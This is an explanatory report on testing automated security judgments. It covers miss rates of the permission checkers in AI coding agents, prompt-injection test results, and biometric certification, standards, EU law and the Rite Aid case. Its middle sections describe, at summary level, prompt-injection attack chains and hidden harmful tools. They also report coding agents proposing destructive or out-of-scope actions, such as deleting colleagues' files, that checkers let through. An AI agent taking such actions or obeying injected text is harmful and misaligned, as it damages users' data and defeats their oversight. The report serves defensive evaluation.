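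That is a sound way to check that a fix works beyond the known examples. The headline result, a fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, is weaker evidence of this because it combines the unseen attacks with those Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic. It reports no further round in which Apollo adapted its attacks to the stronger checker.

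### Prompt injection

Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injections. Trajectory wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Counted by scenario, the rule of three implies that such attacks would work in fewer than about 4% of scenarios. Counting all 720 unsuccessful attempts separately would put the success rate below about 0.4%, but only if the attempts were independent, and repeated runs of a scenario aren't. The 4% figure is safer for a company, which will face scenarios that Trajectory didn't write.

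The test also doesn't show how much the checker contributed, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. With permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the difference between two and none could easily be chance. The checker for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a larger measured effect. GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 19.03% of the attacks with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic, a competitor, commissioned that comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

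Trajectory had also optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the newer models faced fixed attacks rather than an attacker who adapted to them. On 26 August, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* an attack chain that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Both results can be right, since an attack can work most of the time in one scenario even if none succeed in 72 others, but the one success matters more to a company that worries about attackers.

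### Permissions nobody needs

An attack test can't show whether a defence would block a dangerous action if the agent never proposes that action. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests defences on actions the agent hadn't proposed. It takes 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and, for each, generates tool calls that the task doesn't require. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a rent payment to the amount in the landlord's letter. The defence should allow that change but block a call that redirects a different payment to a stranger, even though both use the same tool.

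The researchers weighted each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible look at the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action involving money or other people. Auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls by weight. Four research defences using the same model, Sonnet 5, allowed 8% to 11%. Auto mode would also have permitted everything required for 74 of 581 attacks included in the benchmark.

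However, it was the least obstructive. It refused at most eight of 316 legitimate calls and lowered the share of tasks completed by only 3.4 percentage points, while three of the other defences lowered it by 11 to 35 points. Progent did not reduce task completion and allowed 10% of the unneeded calls by weight, but it refused 13% of the same legitimate calls.

This standard is somewhat unfair to auto mode, which Anthropic designed to stop destructive, irreversible or outward-facing actions, not every unnecessary check of a bank balance. But when Sharma and colleagues tripled the weight of the most harmful calls, auto mode still scored only 28%. The checker also relies heavily on the user's words. When the researchers put the instruction to make a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call.

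### Harm that the command doesn't show

A checker can't always determine what a command will do from its text. For example, "make clean" runs whatever instructions the project's author has stored under that name. It might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool also deletes or overwrites a file that it should leave alone. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and the same command, but with a harmless tool. A checker that sees only the request and the command gets identical input in both cases. On average it must therefore block both equally often:

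share of harmful commands caught = share of safe twins blocked

If an automatic permission check misses 20% of the harmful commands, it has to block 80% of the safe ones. Improving the model's judgement cannot change that.

Auto mode blocked something in only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues then replaced its checker with their own system, Caper, keeping the same agent and judging model. Caper runs the command in a sealed copy of the project, records which files change and which connections the command attempts, and shows the judging model a summary. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. With Caper, 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and 2.0% of the safe twins were blocked.

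On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, the agent caused harm in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. The same agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step, but it ran in different software, so the difference from 14.8% isn't due only to the checker. Wu and colleagues used models from other companies (GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge), so this tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells. They also invented Caper themselves, and their tests didn't include an attacker who might write a tool that behaves well in the sealed copy and badly afterwards.

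### Limits the user never stated

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published the most informative study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They tested the checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on Ji and colleagues' 128 requests and recorded every action that reached a checker. They counted an action as out of scope if it touched an object that the benchmark's answer key didn't permit.

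| | Out-of-scope actions missed | 95% interval | Permitted actions blocked | Tasks that ended with out-of-scope changes, of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 35–72% | 37% | 13 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 85–97% | 10% | 54 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 64–90% | 31% | 24 |

The miss rates aren't a fair way to rank the checkers, because each one judged its own agent's actions. The last column is closer to what a user would notice, and it depends on the agent as well as the checker. Claude Code did best on that measure partly because its agent proposed fewer out-of-scope actions. The researchers could not show for any of the three products that the checker blocked out-of-scope actions more often than it blocked permitted ones.

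Yang and colleagues sent the same recorded actions to a stronger model from each vendor, and the checks did not become more reliable overall. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second verdict, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks therefore rose from 23 to 134.

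Giving the checker more information didn't help much either. When the researchers ran the same procedure with nine models, the miss rate was 58% with the usual input, 62% with tool results added, and 59% with each object's owner and status added as well.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user never says so. Data on who owns each file would not let a checker determine whether the user wanted a colleague's files deleted.

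Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that gave its authorization scope, the set of objects and actions the user has actually permitted. For the experiment files, it limited deletion to files in the development area that belonged to the user and to one component. They had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| | Missed before | Missed after | Permitted actions blocked before | Permitted actions blocked after |
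|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's first figure is 67% here and 54% above because the checker gave different verdicts on the same 24 actions when asked again. A third run gave 42%.)

Adding a sentence that stated the scope reduced both kinds of error. In 384 new runs with that sentence, the agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions. The share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%.

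Some of the remaining misses come from hiding tool results from the checker. If the user says "cancel only my jobs" and the agent cancels number 4417, the checker still needs information about who owns that job. The common procedure missed 60% of such cancellations when it had the scope but no tool results, and 4% when it had both. A designer who withholds tool results to keep prompt injections out gives up much of the benefit of a clear scope. Supplying only a few facts from a trusted source, such as the job's owner, might avoid the trade-off, but the study didn't test that against attackers. Codex's checker does see tool results, but in one run it approved 16 of the 76 out-of-scope actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

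It is debatable whether a checker errs when it approves something the user never ruled out. A developer who asks an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets may well mean all of them. But the November misses are errors by Anthropic's own, stricter standard. According to its launch post, auto mode should block an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the most similar name, because that job may belong to someone else.

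### Why the figures don't contradict each other

The tests gave the checker different kinds of cases, and the versions changed between them:

| Cases | Who ran the test | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work by Anthropic employees, March | Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Vague requests, April | Ji and colleagues | 81%, or 70% of those checked | 32% of those checked |
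| Obviously dangerous commands, August | Anthropic, with hired testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Invented attacks, August | Apollo, working with Anthropic | 7% | Not reported |
| Calls that a task didn't need, September | Sharma and colleagues, universities and Microsoft | 30%, weighted by harm | 1–3% |
| Harm hidden inside a tool, October | Wu and colleagues, a university | 63% of tasks harmed | 4% of tasks |
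| Vague requests, November | Yang and colleagues, universities | 54% | 37% |
| The same requests with the scope stated | Yang and colleagues | 8% | 2% |

The checker does well when the danger is visible in the command and badly when it depends on information the checker doesn't have, such as an unstated limit or the contents of a script. Anthropic ran or commissioned all the tests with the lowest miss rates except the one that stated the scope. Outsiders ran that test and the others. This pattern need not reflect bad faith, since both sides chose reasonable questions. Anthropic mostly tested for visible danger, while the outsiders looked for weak points.

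A company's own miss rate depends on its mixture of cases. Suppose that a share *w* of the dangerous actions its agents propose are obviously dangerous and the rest break limits that nobody stated. Using the August and November figures, the overall miss rate is

*w* × 11% + (1 − *w*) × 54%

If two companies use the same checker, it might miss about 20% of dangerous actions at the company where 80% of them are obvious, and about 45% at the company where only 20% are. If both companies state the scope of every request and the miss rate for actions that aren't obvious falls to 8%, the checker misses about 10% of dangerous actions at each company.

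### Which uses the evidence supports

Automatic permission checks are best supported as a replacement for running without any checks. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents with and without a review of each permission request. Planted attacks achieved 29.2% of their aims with review and 95.6% without it. For Claude Code, the figures were 43% and 100%. The exact numbers mean little, because the reviewer was a separate small model rather than auto mode's checker and the comparison used only two coding tasks. But every test in the table above found a miss rate below 100%, which is the rate for a user who has switched all checks off.

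The evidence also favours auto mode over routine clicking in work that is easy to undo. Suppose a company has 50 developers whose agents make 100,000 checked calls a month, and one call in 10,000 is dangerous, or 120 a year. At the launch miss rate of 17%, about 20 dangerous actions would get through each year. That rate comes from a small sample, so the number could be from 11 to 36, and at the November rate it would be 65. If the agents work on copies of the code and have no access to live systems, a miss might cost $100 of someone's time to repair, so even 65 misses would cost only $6,500 a year. The 0.4% false-alarm rate adds about eight blocked calls per developer each month, most of which the agent deals with by itself. The hired testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, so going back to prompts would probably let more of them through.

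The answer changes if the same agents can reach the production database. Suppose the directors will accept one serious loss in five years, and every missed dangerous action causes one. The agents would propose 600 dangerous actions in that time, so the checker could miss at most about 0.17% of them. The miss rate estimated at launch is 100 times that limit. Showing that a checker meets the limit would take a test of about 1,800 dangerous actions with no misses, and Anthropic's test had 52 actions. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

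That advice works only if the person reviews few enough actions to read each one. Some customers already divide the work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who block the most dangerous commands outright in their settings. One of them goes back to manual approval when the agent's work will reach other teams. Taking the production password away from the agent is even better, because that limit doesn't depend on the checker.

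The evidence doesn't support relying on auto mode alone when the agent reads web pages or runs code that strangers wrote. The injection test used only fixed attacks, and harm occurred in most tasks in the hidden-tool test. wunderwuzzi advises running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it, whether or not auto mode is on. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, cutting off network access reduced the attacks' success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also reduced the share of task requirements the agents met from 91% to 66%, mostly because the agents could no longer download what they needed. Allowing access only to approved sites would presumably interfere less with the tasks but also give less protection.

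When a request is vague, the easiest improvement is for the user to say what the agent may touch. Adding one sentence that did this helped the checkers more than using a stronger model. However, Yang and colleagues wrote their sentences from the answer key, so each one contained every limit that mattered. A developer in a hurry will leave some out, and nobody has yet measured how well the checkers perform when the stated scope is only partly right. A company can reduce the problem by writing its standing limits once, in the settings that the checker reads, so that developers have to add only the limits specific to the task.

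## What certificates, standards and laws require

Laboratories test and certify fingerprint and face recognition products, so a company that can't collect 3,000 attacks for its own test can look for a certificate instead. The laboratories count how often a product accepts the wrong person, rejects the right one or accepts a fake, and fail products that exceed fixed limits. For most other security functions, certificates and laws deal more with how the vendor built the product than with how often it errs.

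### Limits for fingerprints and faces

Modern face matchers are machine-learning systems trained on large collections of photographs. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes logging in without passwords, covers two kinds of product. One is the fingerprint reader or camera that unlocks a device. The other compares a selfie with the picture on an identity document, as when someone opens a bank account from home.

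| Certificate | People in the matching test | Wrong person accepted | Right person rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% of each kind |
| Device, Level 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% of each kind |
| Device, Level 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% of each kind |
| Device, Level 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% of each kind |
| Remote, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% of each kind, 4% overall |
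| Remote, Level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 5% or 7% | 7% of each kind, 4% overall |

(One paragraph of the requirements gives different limits on accepting the wrong person at device Levels 1+ and 2, but the document's own table and worked examples agree with the figures here.)

Accepting the wrong person is a miss, and rejecting the right one is a false alarm. The vendor chooses the threshold and can't change it during the test, so a product has to meet the limits on both errors at the same setting. At the strictest limit, one in 10,000, a stranger has the same chance of being accepted as of guessing a random four-digit PIN on one try.

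It may seem odd that 245 people are enough to test such a low rate. The laboratory compares each person's recorded login attempts with everyone else's stored fingerprint or face. With *n* people, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

so 245 people supply 29,890 pairs. If no pair matches, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence. FIDO requires only 80% confidence, for which the 3 in the rule becomes 1.61, and the upper limit falls to 0.0054%. At this lower confidence, a product exactly at the limit has a one-in-five chance of passing, compared with one in 20 at 95%. FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by bad luck.

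The pairs aren't independent, because each person appears in 244 of them and someone with a very ordinary face might cause several false matches. The laboratory allows for this by bootstrapping. It draws 245 people at random from the group, with repeats allowed, recalculates the rate, and does this at least 1,000 times. The product passes if the rate is below the limit in at least 80% of the draws. If the test produced no false matches, every draw gives a rate of zero, so the laboratory uses the 1.61 rule instead. That rule treats all the pairs as independent, so it somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence.

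These tests involve strangers who present their own face or finger. FIDO warns that the resulting rate "does not provide any information" about a dedicated attack, so there is a separate test with fake faces or fingers.

### The test with fakes

The laboratory recruits 15 people and makes 14 kinds of fake for each of them. Six kinds, such as a printed photograph or a cheap deepfake video shown on a phone, take less than a day and no special skill to make. The other eight, such as a paper mask or a gelatine fingerprint, take up to a week and some skill, and four of those have to suit the technology of the product under test. The laboratory tries each of the 210 fakes ten times.

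This describes the attacker much better than most AI security tests do, because it specifies time, skill, equipment and how hard it is to obtain the victim's picture or fingerprint. It also shows that the laboratory doesn't test a harder class of attacks, which includes silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and the more sophisticated deepfakes.

A 7% limit allows ten successes in the 150 tries with one kind of fake. All ten could come from the same person's fake, so a product can pass even if an attacker could impersonate one of the 15 people every time. FIDO also requires remote products to stop after five tries. If each try had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would get in 30% of the time:

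1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30

The separate limit for each kind of fake matters because an attacker will use whichever kind works best, and an average across kinds could hide how well it works. The scheme is weaker in requiring the laboratory to give the vendor its recipes well before the test, because the vendor could then prepare for exactly those fakes. This is close to the data snooping that Arp and colleagues found in most of the papers they checked.

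FIDO takes much of its method from two international standards. ISO/IEC 19795 covers how to measure matching errors, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 (current edition 2023) covers how to test products with fakes and report the results. The second standard describes methods and classifies known attacks, but whoever runs the test sets the pass mark. A vendor's claim to be "ISO 30107-3 compliant" therefore means little until the buyer knows the laboratory's pass mark. The testing company iBeta allowed 1% of fakes to succeed at its Level 2, according to its *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022). That is stricter than FIDO's 7%, but iBeta used only five kinds of fake, with at most $300 of materials for each, and six or ten people.

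FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* has a short certificate entry for version 9.0.3 of iProov's Dynamic Liveness at remote Level 1. The product accepted the wrong person 0.021% of the time, rejected the right one 0.14% of the time and accepted no fakes. If the laboratory ran only the minimum number of tests, it made 2,100 attempts with 210 fakes. The upper limit on the fakes' success rate is then 0.14% if every attempt counts as independent, or 1.4% if each fake counts as one trial. Each kind of fake covered only 15 people, so any one kind could still work against as many as 18% of people. A buyer still learns far more from this entry than from anything Microsoft publishes about its email agent's miss rate.

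### After an update

Each certificate names a version. For device components, the certification policy of the FIDO Alliance (2024) makes the next step depend on what the vendor changed:

| Change | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Minor software change that doesn't affect matching | The vendor explains the change |
| Major software change that affects matching, same sensor | The laboratory retests on the data from the earlier test |
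| Minor hardware change that doesn't affect performance | The laboratory reviews the vendor's explanation and test data |
| Hardware change that affects performance | A new certification |
| Any software change together with a new sensor | A new certification |

Retesting on old data is easy enough to do after every important update, but FIDO permits it only if the vendor never received the data. A company that keeps old attacks to run on each new version of an email filter needs the same precaution.

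The first row is the weak point because retraining has unpredictable effects, so a vendor can't know that an update leaves matching unaffected without testing it. Certificates for remote face verification also last three years, which is a long time given how quickly deepfake tools improve.

### Injected video

An attacker can show a fake to the camera or feed a video directly into the software in place of the camera's picture. The FIDO Alliance has cited a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which ranks deepfakes shown to the camera and deepfakes injected behind it as the two biometric attacks that are hardest to mitigate. FIDO's test with fakes covers only those shown to the camera. For injection, the vendor describes its protections in writing and the laboratory checks the description. A product could therefore accept every injected video and still have a certificate showing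 that it accepted 0.00% of fakes.

A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection attacks. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that iBeta began offering tests against it in June, ahead of an international standard planned for 2027. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), does not cover fakes shown to the camera, so a buyer concerned about both kinds of attack needs two certificates.

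The buyer should also check that both certificates cover the same version and threshold. According to iProov (2026), whose product passed, the specification lets a product reject up to 15% of legitimate users, two to three times what FIDO allows. A vendor could pass the injection test at a strict setting and sell the product at a lenient one. iProov's product rejected 1.3% of legitimate users in the injection test, about nine times the rate on its FIDO certificate, though the two tests may define a rejection differently.

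### Why other functions are harder to certify

Face verification answers one narrow question, whether this is the person on record. The laboratory recruited the people, so it knows the right answer and can count the errors. There are also few enough ways of holding a fake up to a camera that experts can list them and rank them by difficulty. The other functions meet these conditions less well:

| Function | Is the question narrow? | Can a tester count the errors? | Is there a usable list of attacks? |
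|---|---|---|---|
| Face verification | Yes | Yes | Yes, for fakes shown to the camera |
| Malware detection | Mostly | Mostly, apart from borderline programs | Yes, but it dates quickly |
| Alert triage | Only for one type of alert | Only after investigation | Partly |
| Permission checking | No | Only if the user has stated the scope | No |

Malware detection comes closest, but the attacks it has to detect change much faster than people's faces do, so detectors can quickly fall out of date.

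Someone has to investigate each alert to find out whether the system triaged it correctly, and two analysts may still disagree. The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used list of attackers' techniques. A laboratory could use it to choose attacks on a network, but no list can cover all the ways of wording a fraudulent email.

Permission checking is hardest because the right answer depends on what the user wanted, which users often leave unstated. When the user states thescope of authorization, two examiners can usually agree on whether an action exceeds it. A laboratory could therefore certify a permission checker for requests with a stated scope, but would struggle to certify one for the vague requests people often write.

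Biometric testers can also collect cases more easily, because each pair of people provides one. Adding ten people to a group of 245 creates about 2,500 new pairs. Comparing email attacks with one another does not test the filter, so 300 attacks provide only 300 cases.

### What product tests and Common Criteria evaluations certify

Independent laboratories have tested antivirus products for decades. AV-Comparatives, in Austria, exposes them to a few hundred live threats over several months and also counts false alarms. If a product blocked all of 400 independent threats, its miss rate would be below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. Buyers of AI triage agents have no measurement as good. But the result applies only to threats circulating at the time, not to malware that attackers rewrite until the product misses it. The test also covers the whole product, including written rules and lists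 of known malicious files, so it doesn't show how well the learned part would do alone.

MITRE tests products by imitating the methods of known attackers, and publishes what each product detected at each step, without a score or a pass mark. A security team can use the results to see which techniques a product detects, but the tests include too few attacks to establish a miss rate.

Many governments use the Common Criteria scheme (ISO/IEC 15408) when they buy security products. The vendor lists the security functions its product is meant to have, often following a standard list for that type of product. A licensed laboratory then studies the design, tests the functions and looks for vulnerabilities. The certificate may carry an assurance level from 1 to 7, which reflects how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims, not how many attacks the product catches.

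This kind of testing suits products that follow written rules. If an intrusion detector should raise an alarm whenever network traffic matches a certain pattern, the laboratory can send that traffic and check for the alarm. A language model that judges emails has no such list of patterns. The laboratory could confirm that the model labels messages, records its verdicts and accepts instructions only from administrators, and the product could be certified even if it missed half of all attacks. The certificate also covers only one version in one configuration. Because an evaluation can take many months, a hosted model may well have changed before the certificate is issued.

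### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how this was measured. It must also protect the system against attacks such as corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no maximum error rate, so a provider that declares a miss rate of 20% could comply if that level is appropriate for the system's purpose.

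Most of the security functions discussed so far probably fall outside this article. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply, but according to its preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. The list also excludes biometric systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as face login or the comparison of a selfie with a passport. But a shop that compares its visitors' faces with a watchlist would be using a high-risk system, if other laws allowed it at all. This practice led to a US order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. A tool that scores employees as possible insider threats might also be high-risk, because the list covers systems that monitor workers' behaviour.

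These exemptions make some sense in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, since most missed phishing emails cost money and don't injure anyone. They make less sense for a system that can switch off machines at a water company. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, an AI system qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent could do that by wrongly isolating the computers that control the pumps. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it can't override an article, so the water company's agent may not be exempt even if the vendor sells it for cybersecurity.

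The July regulation also postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. As of late 2026, Article 15 doesn't yet bind anyone. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Regulators will have to decide whether replacing the language model inside a product is a significant design change. It usually should count as one, because two releases of the same model can differ a lot.

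One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards weren't ready. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement, so the standard could turn a vague phrase like "appropriate level" into something testable. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the duties took effect. Without them, a provider has to decide for itself what is appropriate, and a regulator may disagree.

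The amended Act provides for outside assessors who specialise in generative AI or agents. However, an assessor can be authorised for a technology only in combination with a regulated product or a biometric system. An assessor could examine an agent inside a medical device, but the Act has no category for an agent that triages email or checks commands.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, is more relevant to most security software. It lists antivirus programs, intrusion detectors and systems that collect security logs among the "important" products that face stricter assessment. Its requirements include secure default settings and the repair of vulnerabilities. These make an antivirus program harder to hack, but they don't limit how much malware it may miss. Under the July regulation, a high-risk AI system that satisfies the relevant conditions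 of this law also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but its provider must still address accuracy and robustness separately.

### ETSI and NIST

The European standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, a security baseline for AI systems. It is based on a British code of practice and sets out 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. Under the standard, developers should test a system's security before release and treat a major update as a new version that needs testing again. This is close to what FIDO requires, but ETSI doesn't specify how many attacks to try or how many may succeed.

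The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two projects on the subject. One is the Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. One of the profile's three parts covers using AI for defence, so the profile addresses delegation more directly than the other documents do. It lists outcomes an organisation should achieve and suggests which to prioritise, but it doesn't specify error rates.

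The control overlays that NIST proposed in August 2025 are more detailed. They select controls from the agency's security catalogue and adapt them to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Many of these controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. The existing control on malicious software, for example, requires an organisation to address false alarms and their effect on availability, but sets no limit on their number. A company could record its own required miss rate and false-alarm rate in an overlay, but it would have to work out the numbers itself.

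NIST sets a numerical requirement when the task allows one. Its digital identity guidelines for federal agencies cap false matches in biometric login at one in 10,000, the same as FIDO's strictest limit.

| Document | What it sets | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO biometric requirements | Numbers and a test method | No, unless a buyer requires the certificate |
| ISO/IEC 19795 and 30107-3 | A test method | No, unless a scheme or contract adopts it |
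| Common Criteria | A process for checking claimed functions | Only where a buyer or government requires it |
| AI Act, Article 15 | A process, including a duty to declare accuracy | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A process | Yes, for products sold in the EU, mostly from December 2027 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A process | No |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Outcomes and priorities | No |
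| NIST control overlays | Safeguards, with some values left to the organisation | Not for companies, though federal agencies have to use the underlying catalogue |

### Whether to certify language models now

None of these schemes certifies that a language model makes security decisions within a stated error rate. Several AI companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but that standard covers how a company manages its AI work. A buyer therefore can't use the certificate to judge the miss rate of a vendor's email agent.

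The best argument for creating a certificate is that most buyers can't do the testing themselves. If 15 companies with 200 account attacks a year each pooled their cases, a laboratory would have 3,000 after one year, instead of the 15 years one company would need. Collecting 3,000 independent cases would take somewhat longer, because the same criminals attack many companies. The laboratory could also keep its cases secret from vendors and test every product on the same ones, so buyers could compare products directly.

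A certification scheme can be useful before its tests are strict or complete. A January 2018 draft of FIDO's requirements let a product accept up to 20% of attempts with most kinds of fake and up to 50% with the rest. FIDO tightened the limit to 7% in 2020, though it added an easier level at 15% a year later. It began covering deepfake videos in 2023 and remote face verification in 2024. If FIDO had waited until it could test every attack, including injected video, buyers would still have no figures.

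Opponents can reply that an early certificate for a language model would mislead people more than one for a fingerprint reader did. A laboratory using only fixed attacks would have certified the prompt-injection defence MetaSecAlign, which an adaptive attacker can nearly always beat. Vendors would also train their models to pass the test. If many companies bought the same certified product, an attacker who found one message that got through could use it against all of them.

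Frequent updates also complicate testing. A laboratory can rerun stored attacks on a new version in a few hours, but it has to repeat the adaptive test from the beginning because the attacker needs to search for the new version's weaknesses. A large vendor could easily pay for a test like the one in the invented email filter example for each major version, but no laboratory can test what each customer's analysts teach the agent after installation.

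These objections are convincing against a general certificate for "secure AI agents", which would combine tasks with different attackers and consequences of error. They are much weaker against a certificate for one narrow function, such as deciding whether a reported email is an attack. Such a certificate could give both error rates at one threshold, the period the emails came from, and the number of frauds that got through within 10, 100 and 1,000 tries. It would lapse when the vendor changed the model, unless the laboratory repeated the tests. It would not need a pass mark at first, because an acceptable miss rate depends on what each buyer lets the system do.

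A buyer could then treat the certificate as earlier evidence and use conservative Bayesian inference to shorten its own test. This works only if the certificate supports a miss rate lower than, not just equal to, the rate the buyer requires.

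## Cases where delegation came before testing

An organisation that finds no suitable certificate can still deploy a system. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters. According to US regulators, it never measured how often the software misidentified people.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

In a December 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Rite Aid store staff added pictures of suspects to a watchlist and that the company trained security employees to "push for as many enrollments as possible" (FTC, 2023). Cameras photographed customers who came in, and when the software matched one with a picture on the list, it sent an alert with an instruction to employees' phones. For most people on the list, the alert told employees to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police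 if they refused. Rite Aid settled the case, so these details remain allegations.

Rite Aid formally left the decision to employees, telling them to act on a match only if they believed it was correct. But alerts generally did not include the software's confidence score, and the training materials barely mentioned false matches. With so little information, employees could easily trust the software too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

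Rite Aid had no evidence that its facial recognition software was accurate before the rollout. Its first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications, and Rite Aid did not ask for test results. It tried the software in a few stores first but did not count the false matches. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". When Rite Aid changed vendors, it again asked for no evidence of accuracy.

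The system's failures were obvious even without a careful study. In five days, one picture on the list produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Staff in the Bronx added another picture in May 2020. By July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them from the Los Angeles area. These were nearly 5% of all alerts in the period, so the system must have sent more than 20,000. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. They also called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

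A certificate for face login would not have helped much, because login software compares each person with one record, while a shop compares each customer with everyone on its list. If a comparison has an independent chance *f* of a false match and there are *N* people on the list, the chance that an innocent customer sets off at least one alert is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

At FIDO's strictest limit, one false match in 10,000, a list of 20,000 people would trigger alerts for 86% of innocent customers. Reducing that to one customer in 1,000 would require a false-match rate of about one in 20 million. Rite Aid's software must have done much better than FIDO's limit, or staff would have received alerts on their phones almost constantly. Still, each picture that staff added increased the number of false alerts, and poor-quality pictures increased it most.

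Counting false matches during the pilot would have exposed the problem. After the rollout, Rite Aid could still have found many errors without labelling any pictures, by looking for alerts that placed the same person in distant locations within an impossibly or implausibly short time. There were more than 2,000 of these between December 2019 and July 2020. The second vendor's software also let employees mark a "Bad Match", but employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts, and Rite Aid did not enforce its rule requiring them to record one.

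A single false-alarm rate for all Rite Aid stores would have hidden part of the harm. About 80% of the company's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low confidence scores, which made them more likely to be wrong.

A federal court approved the settlement on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and requires the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, the FTC announced. Before using another automated biometric security system, Rite Aid will need "solid proof" that it is accurate, according to the FTC's guidance on the case. The company must also shut the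 system down if it has reason to believe that errors are contributing to a risk of harm. The guidance gives no maximum error rate, so Rite Aid would still have to work out how accurate the system must be.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technologies sells gates that look like metal detectors and use sensors and AI to tell weapons from keys and phones. Guards search the people the gate flags and let everyone else in. A school that installs one has delegated the judgment of what is harmless to the AI, as the company with the email agent did.

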